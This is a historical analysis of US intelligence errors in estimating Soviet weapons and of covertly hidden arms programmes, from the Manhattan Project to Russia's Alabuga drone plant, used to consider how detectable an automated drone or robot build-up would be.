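In their first forecasts, made between 1954 and March 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. By December the analysts were forecasting that it would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

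Kaplan dates the forecast of 500 slightly differently and finds no solid evidence behind it. He says Air Force Intelligence had expected 500 bombers, and when they did not appear, it changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. In 1958 it used U-2 photographs to measure the floor space of missile factories, applied another learning curve, and essentially confirmed the forecast. This was weak confirmation because the same method had just failed on bombers.

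Flight tests were better evidence, because American radars could detect them. By August 1958 the CIA knew of six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that there must have been more. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so six were too few for the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959. An intelligence committee looked for extra tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier was right that the forecast did not fit the count of tests, but the mistake was in the forecast.

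*Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes how the forecast came down. In August 1959 a panel of engineers and officers found that the Soviets had carried out 25 ICBM tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected. It concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace rather than as a crash effort. The next estimate, in February 1960, counted missiles on launchers for the first time, since a missile without a launcher was of little use in a surprise attack. Its low figure for the near term was based on the assumption that one plant was making ICBMs, and its high figure on the assumption that two were.

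| Date of estimate | Forecast for | ICBMs | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| August 1960 (Air Force) | mid-1963 | 700 | 91 |
| August 1960 (CIA) | mid-1963 | 400 | 91 |
| August 1960 (Army and Navy) | mid-1963 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 |
| September 1961 | the same month | 10–25 | about 4 |

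In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, said that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the method had changed, and by how much. The new method was right for the same reason that the French had been wrong to treat Germany's industrial potential as a forecast of its aircraft output. But it depended on knowing Soviet intentions, and the agencies disagreed about those. The Air Force believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, while the other agencies thought they wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent.

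By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a single forecast, and the estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy were closest to the truth, but few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took their figures seriously. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain if the Soviet missile force was small. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. The Air Force stood to gain if the Soviet force was large, since that would justify a large American one. These motives were a good reason to check each agency's figures, but no one could have told from them which figures were right.

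Analysts outside the government had even less information. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, received only Air Force estimates. They tested their conclusions by assuming a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 ICBMs instead of 500, and thought these numbers were generously low. They did not know that some agencies were forecasting as few as 50.

### What satellites and a spy changed

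In the spring of 1960, an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites for Soviet ICBMs. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan and listed four others as possible. The Air Force replied that the search had missed the missiles. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and George Keegan, an intelligence officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and missiles, argued that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barns and medieval monasteries.

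Roland Inlow, the deputy head of a CIA task force on the problem, had a better test, which was to estimate the labor and industry that a missile force would require. He calculated that 500 ICBMs would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million, and many factories, based on what American contractors told the CIA about building missile bases in the United States. Analysts saw no sign of activity on that scale. Gaps in the photographs could explain why they had not found a launch site, but not why they had found so few traces of the work needed to build hundreds. An observer could not rely on this test if robots did the construction.

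The U-2 flights ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down on its way to photograph suspected sites, including Plesetsk in the north. In August, the first successful mission of CORONA, a secret satellite programme, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The early pictures were coarse because the camera was designed to show details 20 to 25 feet across, but they were good enough to find a launch complex. More important, the satellites could cover every area where ICBMs might be, which was the only way to show that there was no large force.

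Other evidence helped analysts interpret the photographs. In October 1960 a new type of ICBM exploded at Tyuratam and killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Analysts gradually worked out what had happened from unusual flights into the area and agents' reports, and later tests confirmed that the Soviets were developing a second generation of missiles. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, told them the missile gap was a hoax. He said the Soviet ICBM force barely existed, but warned that the country would eventually have many missiles.

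In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. Their earlier estimates had been too high mainly because they expected the Soviets to deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed huge support facilities and ran on super-cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders decided to wait for a better missile. A long break in testing in 1958–59 had been a clue, but the Air Force took it to mean that development was complete, while the CIA, Army and Navy took it as a sign of unsolved problems.

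Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact.

### When the forecasts were too low

After 1961, American counts of existing Soviet ICBMs were generally accurate. Forecasts were not, and for several years they erred in the opposite direction. Garthoff gives these figures:

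| Year of estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), in Foreign Relations of the United States, shows why short forecasts did better than long ones. By October 1963, analysts had found 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers, some finished and some still under construction. They forecast 205 to 235 working launchers for mid-1964, which was about right because almost all of those launchers were already visible. For 1969 they had no construction to count, so they relied on their judgment that the Soviets wanted an effective deterrent, were not trying to match the United States, and had other uses for the money.

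The analysts also happened to be writing just after the Soviets had interrupted their programme in 1962. The force stayed near 209 launchers until 1965, then grew rapidly. Most of the complexes in the 1963 count had been under construction for about two years, so analysts could use photographs to forecast the force reasonably well for the next year or two. If a builder could put up factories in a few months, photographs would give only a few months' notice.

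Medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, were a similar case. In 1960 analysts thought that the Soviets needed 250 launchers. As satellites kept finding new sites, analysts raised the forecast to 350–450 in September 1961, 550–650 in 1962 and 700–750 in 1963. The final number was 709. The last forecast was accurate because 600 launchers were already finished and 75 more were under construction. Analysts still found it hard to understand why the Soviets wanted so many, as they admitted in the 1963 estimate.

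In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his work at RAND, used ICBM forecasts from the 1960s to attack the belief that Americans always exaggerated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race. He was right for those years, since the Soviets built more than the top of the forecast range in all five comparisons in the table. Critics replied that he had chosen the years and weapons that suited his case. A series starting in 1957, or one that included heavy bombers, would have looked very different.

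### Team B

The low forecasts gave the CIA's critics a good argument. Analysts had assumed for years that Soviet leaders wanted only a modest deterrent, but the leaders had kept building weapons. Members of the president's intelligence advisory board proposed letting outsiders see the same secret data and write a rival estimate. William Colby, then director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The historian Richard Pipes led the main group, which became known as Team B.

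It is sensible to ask outsiders to test an official estimate, as Churchill did in 1940 when he asked a judge, Singleton, to examine the dispute over German air strength. But Singleton questioned both sides, while the sponsors of Team B wanted people who already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly.

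Team B forecast that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It also denied that economic pressure was limiting Soviet nuclear forces, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. Garthoff, a strong critic of the exercise, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong.

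The record of what Soviet leaders believed about nuclear war is less complete. Garthoff has found no evidence that they ever thought they could win one, but he accepts that the debate cannot be fully resolved. Team B's fear of Soviet civil defence also had some basis, since a CIA review that year found the programme larger than the agency had realised. But later CIA studies estimated that even with shelters and a full evacuation of the cities, an American attack would immediately kill about 15 million people.

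Team B's handling of missing evidence is harder to defend. American intelligence had found no Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and Team B treated this as ominous. Analysts who take both evidence and its absence as signs of a threat cannot discover that the threat does not exist.

The official forecasts had meanwhile become too high again, and every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their long-range nuclear forces. In 1972 analysts had expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it arrived in 1988. CIA analysts noticed the pattern in 1982. The forecast for each weapon looked reasonable alone, but together the forecasts implied a huge rise in spending that nobody expected. Suppose ten new weapons each have a 60 per cent chance of arriving on time. An analyst who forecasts every weapon that is likely to arrive on time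 will forecast all ten, but on average only six will arrive on time. If the programmes are independent, the chance that all ten arrive on time is less than 1 in 150.

By 1986 the CIA had a better method, which simulated each programme thousands of times to produce a realistic total. The head of its Soviet office proposed adding a footnote to that year's estimate to explain the problem, but the footnote was not included.

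Soviet intentions remained the hardest thing to judge. On 1 December 1988 the agencies wrote that they saw no convincing evidence of a basic change in how the Soviets would fight a nuclear war. Less than a week later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. CIA analysts had suggested in June that he might make such cuts, but no National Intelligence Estimate had included the possibility.

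### Putting a price on Soviet weapons

The official Soviet defence budget was too small to be credible, so the CIA calculated its own. It counted what the Soviet forces had and bought, estimated what each item cost, and added up the results:

$$C = \sum_i n_i p_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of items of type $i$, such as tanks, submarines or soldiers, and $p_i$ is the cost of one. Analysts used American prices to compare Soviet and American efforts. To find the burden on the Soviet economy, they needed rouble prices, which they often had to infer from the few goods whose prices they knew in both currencies.

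The method was good at detecting changes in the number of weapons but poor at detecting changes in their price. Suppose a country buys 1,000 tanks, which analysts price at 200,000 roubles each. If the analysts then learn that each tank cost 400,000 roubles, their estimate of spending doubles even though the number of tanks hasn't changed.

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence from about 6–8 per cent to about 11–13 per cent, mainly because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more roubles than it had thought. Soviet forces were no larger than before. The new figure meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient, and the economy under more strain, than the CIA had believed, but it was easy to misread as a sudden increase in the threat.

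Using American prices also distorted the estimates. Soviet conscripts earned very little, but analysts valued them at American rates of pay, so a pay rise for American soldiers made the Soviet forces look more expensive.

The CIA also later corrected its estimate of how fast Soviet defence spending was growing. It had estimated growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after 1976, but in 1982 its analysts found that the true rate was about 2 per cent and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. Over six years, spending that grows by 4.5 per cent a year rises by 30 per cent in total, compared with less than 13 per cent at 2 per cent a year.

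There is still no true figure for total Soviet defence spending. The CIA's later estimates put it at 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet output, which Garthoff thinks was almost certainly too low. Soviet planners set prices arbitrarily, so even Soviet leaders did not know what their forces cost. James Noren, a former CIA economist, argues that without the spending estimates American views of Soviet programmes would have been even more alarmist.

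Automation could make prices even less useful. If AI-run factories made drones for a tenth of what the observing country pays for its own, an observer that counted the drones and applied its own prices would overstate the builder's spending tenfold. If it instead divided the builder's drone budget by its own price per drone, it would miss nine out of ten drones.

### What the cameras could not count

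By September 1964, CORONA satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet ICBM complexes then in existence. Four years later, American analysts could say with confidence that the Soviets had started no new ones in the past year. They could tell because an ICBM needed a large, fixed launcher that took a long time to build.

US analysts counted launchers rather than missiles, so their totals left out missiles in reserve or on their way from the factory. In the 1963 estimate, they expected that by mid-1965 each unprotected medium-range launch site could have a second missile available. They inferred this from evidence about production because they could not see it in the photographs. A small drone needs no silo, so counting launchers would be of little use in estimating a stock of drones.

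Warheads were even harder to estimate. In 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. In the mid-1950s American analysts underestimated how much enriched uranium it was producing. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked in the mid-1980s at about 45,000 warheads, over 10,000 more than American estimates. Russia has not published records that would confirm this. But a large error is plausible, because warheads are small and usually kept in guarded storage, and analysts had to estimate their number from the production of nuclear material and the weapons that could carry them.

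American analysts had similar difficulty with the Soviet army. Their estimate of about 175 divisions was probably sound, but they assumed that divisions averaged 70 per cent of full strength, when the true figure was about half that. They had paid most attention to the divisions in East Germany, which were easier to watch and unusually well manned. They also missed changes in the size of Soviet forces, which grew from under 4 million men in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53 and then shrank to about 4 million. American estimates in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million.

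In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had 3,624,000 men under arms, about 700,000 fewer than the United States had estimated. This led the CIA director, Allen Dulles, to order a review. The US military services could not justify many of their figures, and within four months the intelligence agencies accepted that Khrushchev was substantially correct. He had misled them about missiles the year before, so they would have made mistakes if they had either always believed him or always disbelieved him.

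Analysts could sometimes count a weapon without knowing its characteristics. Early in 1963 they could not decide whether a new ICBM, the SS-8, carried a warhead of about 3,500 pounds or one five times heavier. The argument continued until the Soviets paraded the missile through Moscow in November 1964. The missile's size showed that the warhead weighed between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds.

### A tally of the errors

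The table sorts the main American errors by what the analysts were trying to estimate.

| Subject | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Future numbers of large weapons | Heavy bombers (1955–57), tankers (1954–56), submarines (1955–57), aircraft carriers (1954–56), all-weather fighters (1955–56), ICBMs (1957–61), missile-defence launchers (late 1960s), new missiles and bombers (1974–86) | Medium bombers (1954–57), medium-range missiles (1959–62), ICBMs (1963–68) |
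| Military manpower | Late 1950s | Early 1950s |
| Defence spending | Growth after 1976 | Growth in the mid-1950s, share of output before 1976 |
| Nuclear material and warheads | Bombs in 1950 | Enriched uranium in the mid-1950s, total warheads in the 1980s |
| Missile accuracy | 1977–80 | Early 1970s |

This gives 12 overestimates and 9 underestimates. Overestimates are more common because of forecasts of large weapons, of which eight were too high and three too low. Estimates of nuclear stocks, which the Soviets kept out of sight, were too low twice and too high once, but three cases are far too few to establish a pattern. The tally includes no counts of large weapons already in the field after the early 1960s, because by then those counts were usually right.

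The tally does not show how likely the next estimate is to be too high, because it includes only errors, and historians write much less about correct estimates. The missile gap became famous because it affected a presidential election and a great deal of spending, while the low forecasts of medium-range missiles, which were wrong by a factor of nearly three, are much less well known.

The cases are not independent either. The same Air Force analysts, with the same view of Soviet aims, produced the estimates behind both the bomber gap and the missile gap. The low ICBM forecasts in the six annual estimates from 1963 to 1968 all rested largely on one assumption about what the Soviets wanted, so counting each year separately would count the same mistake six times.

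The tally also omits errors that nobody discovered. Errors were much less likely to come to light for a programme that left little to photograph, such as the Soviet effort to make biological weapons, than for aircraft and launch sites, which are hard to hide for long.

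## Weapons production that stayed hidden for years

American analysts misjudged how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would build, but they knew it was building them. In a few other cases, observers missed whole factories, or a whole industry, for years. Germany's covert rearmament before 1935 was a small example, and the larger ones date from the Second World War and after.

### The Manhattan Project

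The Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them building or running factories. One uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had about 5 million square feet of floor space, enough to make 450,000 humanoid robots a year at the density that Denain and Rivière assume. By the summer of 1945 Oak Ridge was using about 300 megawatts, roughly 1 per cent of the country's electricity. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship* reports that about 1,200 residents had to move to make way for plutonium production at Hanford, in Washington State. It attributes the project's secrecy partly to press censorship.

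Germany seems to have missed nearly all of the Manhattan Project. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) searched for signs that it had noticed, mainly in secret British recordings of ten captured German nuclear scientists. On 4 August 1945 Walther Gerlach, an administrator of the German programme, recalled his answer to a British officer who had asked about enemy uranium research: "Absolutely nothing. All the information we got was absurd." When the scientists heard about Hiroshima a few days later, Werner Heisenberg's first reaction was that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms.

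A little information had reached Germany. Heisenberg's contact in Switzerland correctly reported that the Americans had built a heavy-water plant. In early 1945 German intelligence sent questions to a radio station in the United States that it thought was its own, but that the FBI controlled. It asked where the Americans were making heavy water, which laboratories held a lot of uranium, and how they shielded it. By then the huge reactors at Hanford, which used graphite instead of heavy water, had been running for months. Wellerstein thinks that such basic questions, asked so late, are perhaps the best indication of how little Germany knew.

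Germany had no aircraft that could photograph Tennessee and fly home, and the Allies had thoroughly compromised its spy networks. German scientists also believed they were ahead of everyone else, so they had little reason to check.

Less evidence survives about Japan. A committee of Japanese physicists concluded in 1943 that even the United States could not make an atomic bomb in time for the war. A reader of Wellerstein's article pointed to a Japanese documentary, which apparently shows what the country's intelligence officers knew by the summer of 1945. They had reportedly noticed the odd behaviour of the bomber unit preparing to drop the bombs, but believed that the Americans were not enriching uranium.

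The Soviet Union found out early about the American work on uranium fission. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on the subject and that nobody was citing his own discovery in the field. He concluded that the Americans must be working on it in secret. Otto Hahn, one of the captured Germans, also remarked on this silence, though he may have noticed it only in hindsight.

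Soviet spies Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Ray Smith, the historian of one of the Oak Ridge plants, says the spies there included George Koval and Al Slack. Soviet intelligence collected some 10,000 pages of technical material, including plans of the Oak Ridge works. American officials mistakenly believed they had kept the secret. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) recounts that the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed counterintelligence had kept spies from getting any substantial amount of information.

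### Rockets under a mountain, fighters in the woods

Germany's V-2 rocket was the first long-range ballistic missile. Britain had a rough idea of the rocket long before it knew where Germany was making it. In November 1939 an anonymous informant told the British naval attaché in Oslo that Germany was experimenting with rockets and had a research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Collier's official history, says that Britain learned almost nothing more about the rockets for three years. Agents' reports began to arrive in late 1942, aerial photographs showed rockets at Peenemünde in June 1943, and the RAF bombed the station that August.

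The CIA's *Review The Mares Nest*, a review of a book on these weapons, blames the delay mainly on British intelligence not being set up to collect scientific and technical information.

After the raid Germany moved rocket assembly into tunnels near Nordhausen, in the Harz mountains. The tunnels had been a petroleum store, and prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp began converting them, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*. The factory, called the Mittelwerk, had about a million square feet of working space, according to Gilbert's May 1946 article *The Air Offensive Against Germany*. It started production in January 1944. Subterranean Britannica's *Nordhausen V2 Factory and Dora Concentration Camp* gives the workforce in the tunnels as roughly 2,500 Germans and 5,000 prisoners. Across all the V-weapon sites, about 60,000 prisoners did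 forced labour and 20,000 of them died, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Slave Labor Built V-Weapons*.

Between May 1943 and March 1944, the Allies devoted nearly 40 per cent of their reconnaissance flights from Britain to V-weapons, according to *CROSSBOW*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history. Much of this effort went into photographing the French coast, where the images showed seven enormous concrete sites. Allied bombers dropped about 120,000 tons of bombs on these and other suspected launch sites, according to Hunt's *Lost In Space*. An Allied mission inspected the seven sites in 1945 and concluded that Germany had meant only one of them for assembling and firing V-2 rockets. German crews launched the V-2s from small concrete slabs that were almost impossible to find from the air.

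The Allies took longer to discover the factory itself. On 16 July 1944 R. V. Jones, the British scientist who led the investigation, listed production arrangements among the things he still did not know, according to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of Collier's history. By late February 1945 Allied commanders were discussing how to attack the Nordhausen plant, according to Wikipedia. They therefore learned of it between 6 and 14 months after it began production.

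The British had a good estimate of how many rockets Germany had made, although they didn't know how it was organising production. In late July 1944 they believed the total was about 1,000. According to German records, it was 1,900 by mid-September, and the Mittelwerk averaged about 570 a month from August onwards. Subtracting a month and a half of production at that rate leaves just over 1,000 at the end of July. The British were much less accurate about the rocket itself. In June 1943 they thought it might weigh 60 to 100 tons, mostly because they assumed it burned solid fuel, but it weighed about 13 tons.

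Aircraft production is a closer parallel to a surge in robot or drone production. In March and April 1944 Germany spread 27 aircraft plants over 329 locations. Several firms also built fighters in narrow wooden sheds in the forests along the autobahns, and used the road as a runway for test flights. Reconnaissance showed aircraft using the autobahns, but Gilbert writes that no photograph revealed the sheds, and nobody bombed them.

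By Gilbert's account, German production of single-engine fighters grew by 30 per cent in March 1944 and had trebled by September. Output was therefore doubling about every four and a half months, faster than Binder's model economy does under most assumptions. Germany could expand this quickly because many of its plants had been working a single shift, so much of the growth needed no new buildings. Allied intelligence knew that Germany was making fighters but grossly underestimated how many in the months before the Normandy landings.

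Dispersal made production harder to run, though. Firms could move machines and workers easily, but they had too few supervisors for hundreds of small sites. Inspection got worse, and transport was inadequate. Within a few months managers were demanding underground factories where they could bring production together again. An AI-run builder could probably solve the supervision problem by running the same management software at every site, but it would still have to move parts between sites.

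### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, an agency that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, later said it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. The armed forces and other ministries ran their own parts of the programme.

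American satellites could photograph these sites, and US officials suspected for years that the Soviets were breaking the treaty. But a vaccine plant looks much the same in photographs whether or not it is also meant for making weapons. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, but even this did not settle whether the programme existed. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists still found the Soviet explanation plausible in the late 1980s.

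Its scale became clear when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek followed him to the West in 1992 and confirmed his account. By then the agency had existed for more than 15 years. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Much of the programme was reserve capacity. The Soviets designed a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce large quantities in wartime, but it made little in peacetime, so an observer looking for stocks or shipments would have found very few. A state could similarly build robot factories for the civilian market and plan to switch them to weapons later, and there might be no secret production to detect before the switch.

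### Iraq, missed and then imagined

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, attribute the failure to undeclared sites and foreign purchases, which the inspection system was not designed to catch. One of Iraq's methods was an old process that the United States had used at Oak Ridge and then abandoned as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it.

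When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After Iraq's defeat, UN inspectors found more than 20, with the help of an Iraqi defector. Western governments had suspected for years that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but they knew less about the size of his programme.

In the next decade, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and reported weapons production that did not exist. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical weapons agent, much of it made in the previous year. American forces occupied Iraq in 2003, and a search lasting more than a year found no such stocks. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

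Three pieces of evidence had misled the analysts:

- Satellite images showed more tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites. But the United States had also begun photographing those sites more often, and a later commission found that this could explain the apparent increase.
- Iraq was buying strong aluminium tubes. The CIA believed that they were for enriching uranium. The US Energy Department's specialists thought, correctly, that they were for artillery rockets.
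- An Iraqi defector in Germany described mobile factories for biological weapons. He had made them up, and American analysts relied on his story without interviewing him.

The first error is a particular danger when watching for a surge. An observer worried about a rival will order more satellite passes, and twice as many passes will photograph roughly twice as many trucks even if traffic hasn't changed. Counting trucks per image avoids this. The third error shows the limits of relying on defectors, although they had exposed the Soviet programme and helped to expose Iraq's earlier one. The analysts of 2002 also remembered how much their predecessors had missed in 1991, which made it easier to attribute a lack of evidence to good concealment.

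UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Iraq had not revived it, but the invasion began less than two weeks after his report.

### Which advantages a robot build-up would share

| Programme | Size | Time hidden | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 workers at its peak | About 3 years, from Germany and Japan | Its use on Hiroshima |
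| Mittelwerk | 7,500 workers, 1 million sq ft | 6–14 months after production began | Allied intelligence, by an unclear route |
| German forest plants | Clusters of small sheds | Until Germany's defeat | Allied occupation |
| Soviet biological weapons | More than 30,000 workers, about 40 sites | More than 15 years | Defectors |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | More than 20 sites | About 9 years | Defeat, a defector and inspectors |

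The Manhattan Project is the largest case, but it is a poor precedent because its enemies could not see it from above. A commercial satellite would now photograph a building the size of the Oak Ridge plant within days. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes are more worrying, since both survived for years under American satellites, largely because analysts could not tell from the images what was happening inside the buildings. A robot factory's purpose would be just as hard to determine from above, and the factory would not need a cover story because most of what it made could really be for civilian customers.

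The nuclear programmes were much easier to hide because their product was small. The three bombs that the United States exploded in 1945 contained less than 80 kilograms of enriched uranium and plutonium in total. Millions of machines would take up more space, but perhaps less than one would expect. If a boxed attack drone takes up 10 litres, 10 million of them would fill 100,000 cubic metres, or about 1,250 large trucks. Shipping them over a year would take three or four truckloads a day for the whole country. A million humanoid robots, at half a cubic metre each, would take about 17 a day. Neither number would stand out in a large industrial economy. Deliveries of metal, batteries and machine tools to the factories would be harder to miss, but many civilian factories buy those too.

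Tests exposed the V-2 more than its factory did. Polish agents watched the test launches and collected fragments, and a stray rocket landed in Sweden. Drones and robots can be tested indoors or in plain view as civilian products, so testing would be less likely to expose a build-up.

People revealed a great deal in these cases. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and scientists and engineers exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. An automated industry would have far fewer employees who could defect or talk, but the few senior engineers who remained could know more than thousands of assembly workers, as Pasechnik did.

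None of the five programmes hid the existence of an industry that was making machines by the million. The nearest precedent is probably the German fighter programme of 1944. The Allies knew what Germany was making and roughly what it was for, but badly underestimated how many. Similarly, if a country that already sells millions of drones sharply increased production, the secret would be how fast output was growing and what share went to the armed forces.

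### Why these cases give no detection rate

Historians can list only the hidden programmes that someone eventually found, so they can't tell from the list whether five known cases are five out of six or five out of fifty.

Known programmes can also mislead about how long secrecy lasts. Suppose that several secret programmes start in the same year and that observers uncover 10 per cent of the remaining ones each year. The average programme would stay secret for ten years. But a historian writing after 20 years would know only about the 88 per cent already uncovered, which would have stayed secret for about seven years on average. The list above also has a bias in the other direction, because it would leave out a programme that observers caught in its first month.

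Countries whose files and sites were later opened to outsiders offer a partial way around the problem. In Iraq, American planners had identified 2 of more than 20 nuclear sites before the war, or at most 10 per cent. That detection rate covers only one country and one kind of programme, and it can be calculated only because Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors. Germany's forest plants were also discovered because it was defeated, and the United States chose to reveal the Manhattan Project. A builder that stays at peace and keeps its engineers loyal might never appear in the historical record.

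The same difficulty affects false alarms. The United States could confirm the mistake of 2002 because it occupied Iraq and searched the country for more than a year. Where such a search is impossible, an unfounded suspicion can last for decades.

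## What outsiders have seen of arms and drone build-ups in the 2020s

Most of the last century's hidden programmes ended before satellite photographs of foreign factories went on sale. Researchers outside government now buy such photographs routinely and have followed several recent build-ups as they happened. The best documented is at Alabuga, an industrial zone near Yelabuga in Russia's Tatarstan region, where a plant makes the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. This propeller-driven drone can fly about 2,000 kilometres and explodes on its target.

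### Alabuga on the ground and in the news

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by former UN weapons inspector David Albright, has followed the plant since 2022. In 2023 an insider gave internal documents to The Washington Post. Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026) reconstructed the plant's history from archived images in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The table combines these accounts with later press reports.

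| Date | At the plant | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Work starts on two large halls for an earlier project | Nothing |
| August 2022 | Trucks deliver equipment to the halls | Nothing |
| November 2022 | Engineers plan the production line | Russia and Iran have agreed to make drones in Russia |
| January–February 2023 | An Iranian delegation visits | The visit, and a target of 6,000 drones |
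| June 2023 | Alabuga has supplied the army since April | The White House identifies the two halls |
| August 2023 | Workers have made at most about 300 drone bodies | Leaked plans set a deadline of September 2025 |
| September 2024 | Two more halls are ready, and deliveries have passed 6,000 | The Institute reports the new halls and the total |
| July 2025 | At least 104 dormitory blocks are up or under way | Russian state television films the assembly line |
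| February 2026 | The complex has up to 116 buildings | CSIS publishes its study in March |
| May–September 2026 | Defensive towers, more halls and underground workshops go up | Analysts and newspapers report them within months |

The deal became public almost at once, but finding the factory took longer. *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga?* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, February 2023) reported a search of company records, job advertisements and satellite images. The search found Albatross, a maker of surveillance drones that was setting up in 2,200 square metres of the zone, but no link between it and Iran. It did not show who would make the Shaheds, or where. Two halls of 38,000 square metres each had stood in the zone, complete from the outside, since April 2022.

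Albatross was a reasonable lead. *Alabuga Drone Plant* (Seltzer and Caves, 2024) reports that the US Treasury later said Albatross had joined the Shahed project. But the halls drew interest only once someone knew what they were for. CSIS analysts could date the fitting-out to August 2022 because they already knew the address when they went back through old images.

Governments were slow to act on what they knew. When the White House published its photograph in June 2023, it expected the plant to be fully working the following year, though the plant was already shipping drones. In November, Albright and Burkhard (2023) complained in *Visible Progress at Russia's Shahed Drone Production Site* that the company running the plant was still not on American and allied sanctions lists. The first sanctions came in December, 13 months after the first report of the deal.

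Russia made some effort to keep the drone project at Alabuga secret. According to The Washington Post, engineers called the drones "boats" and Iran "Ireland", a retired Federal Security Service official ran security, and managers took away skilled employees' passports. Yet Alabuga also advertised on Telegram for women aged 16 to 22 to work at a centre for drone specialists. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) reports that agents recruiting abroad offered jobs in hospitality or "modern manufacturing" without mentioning drones.

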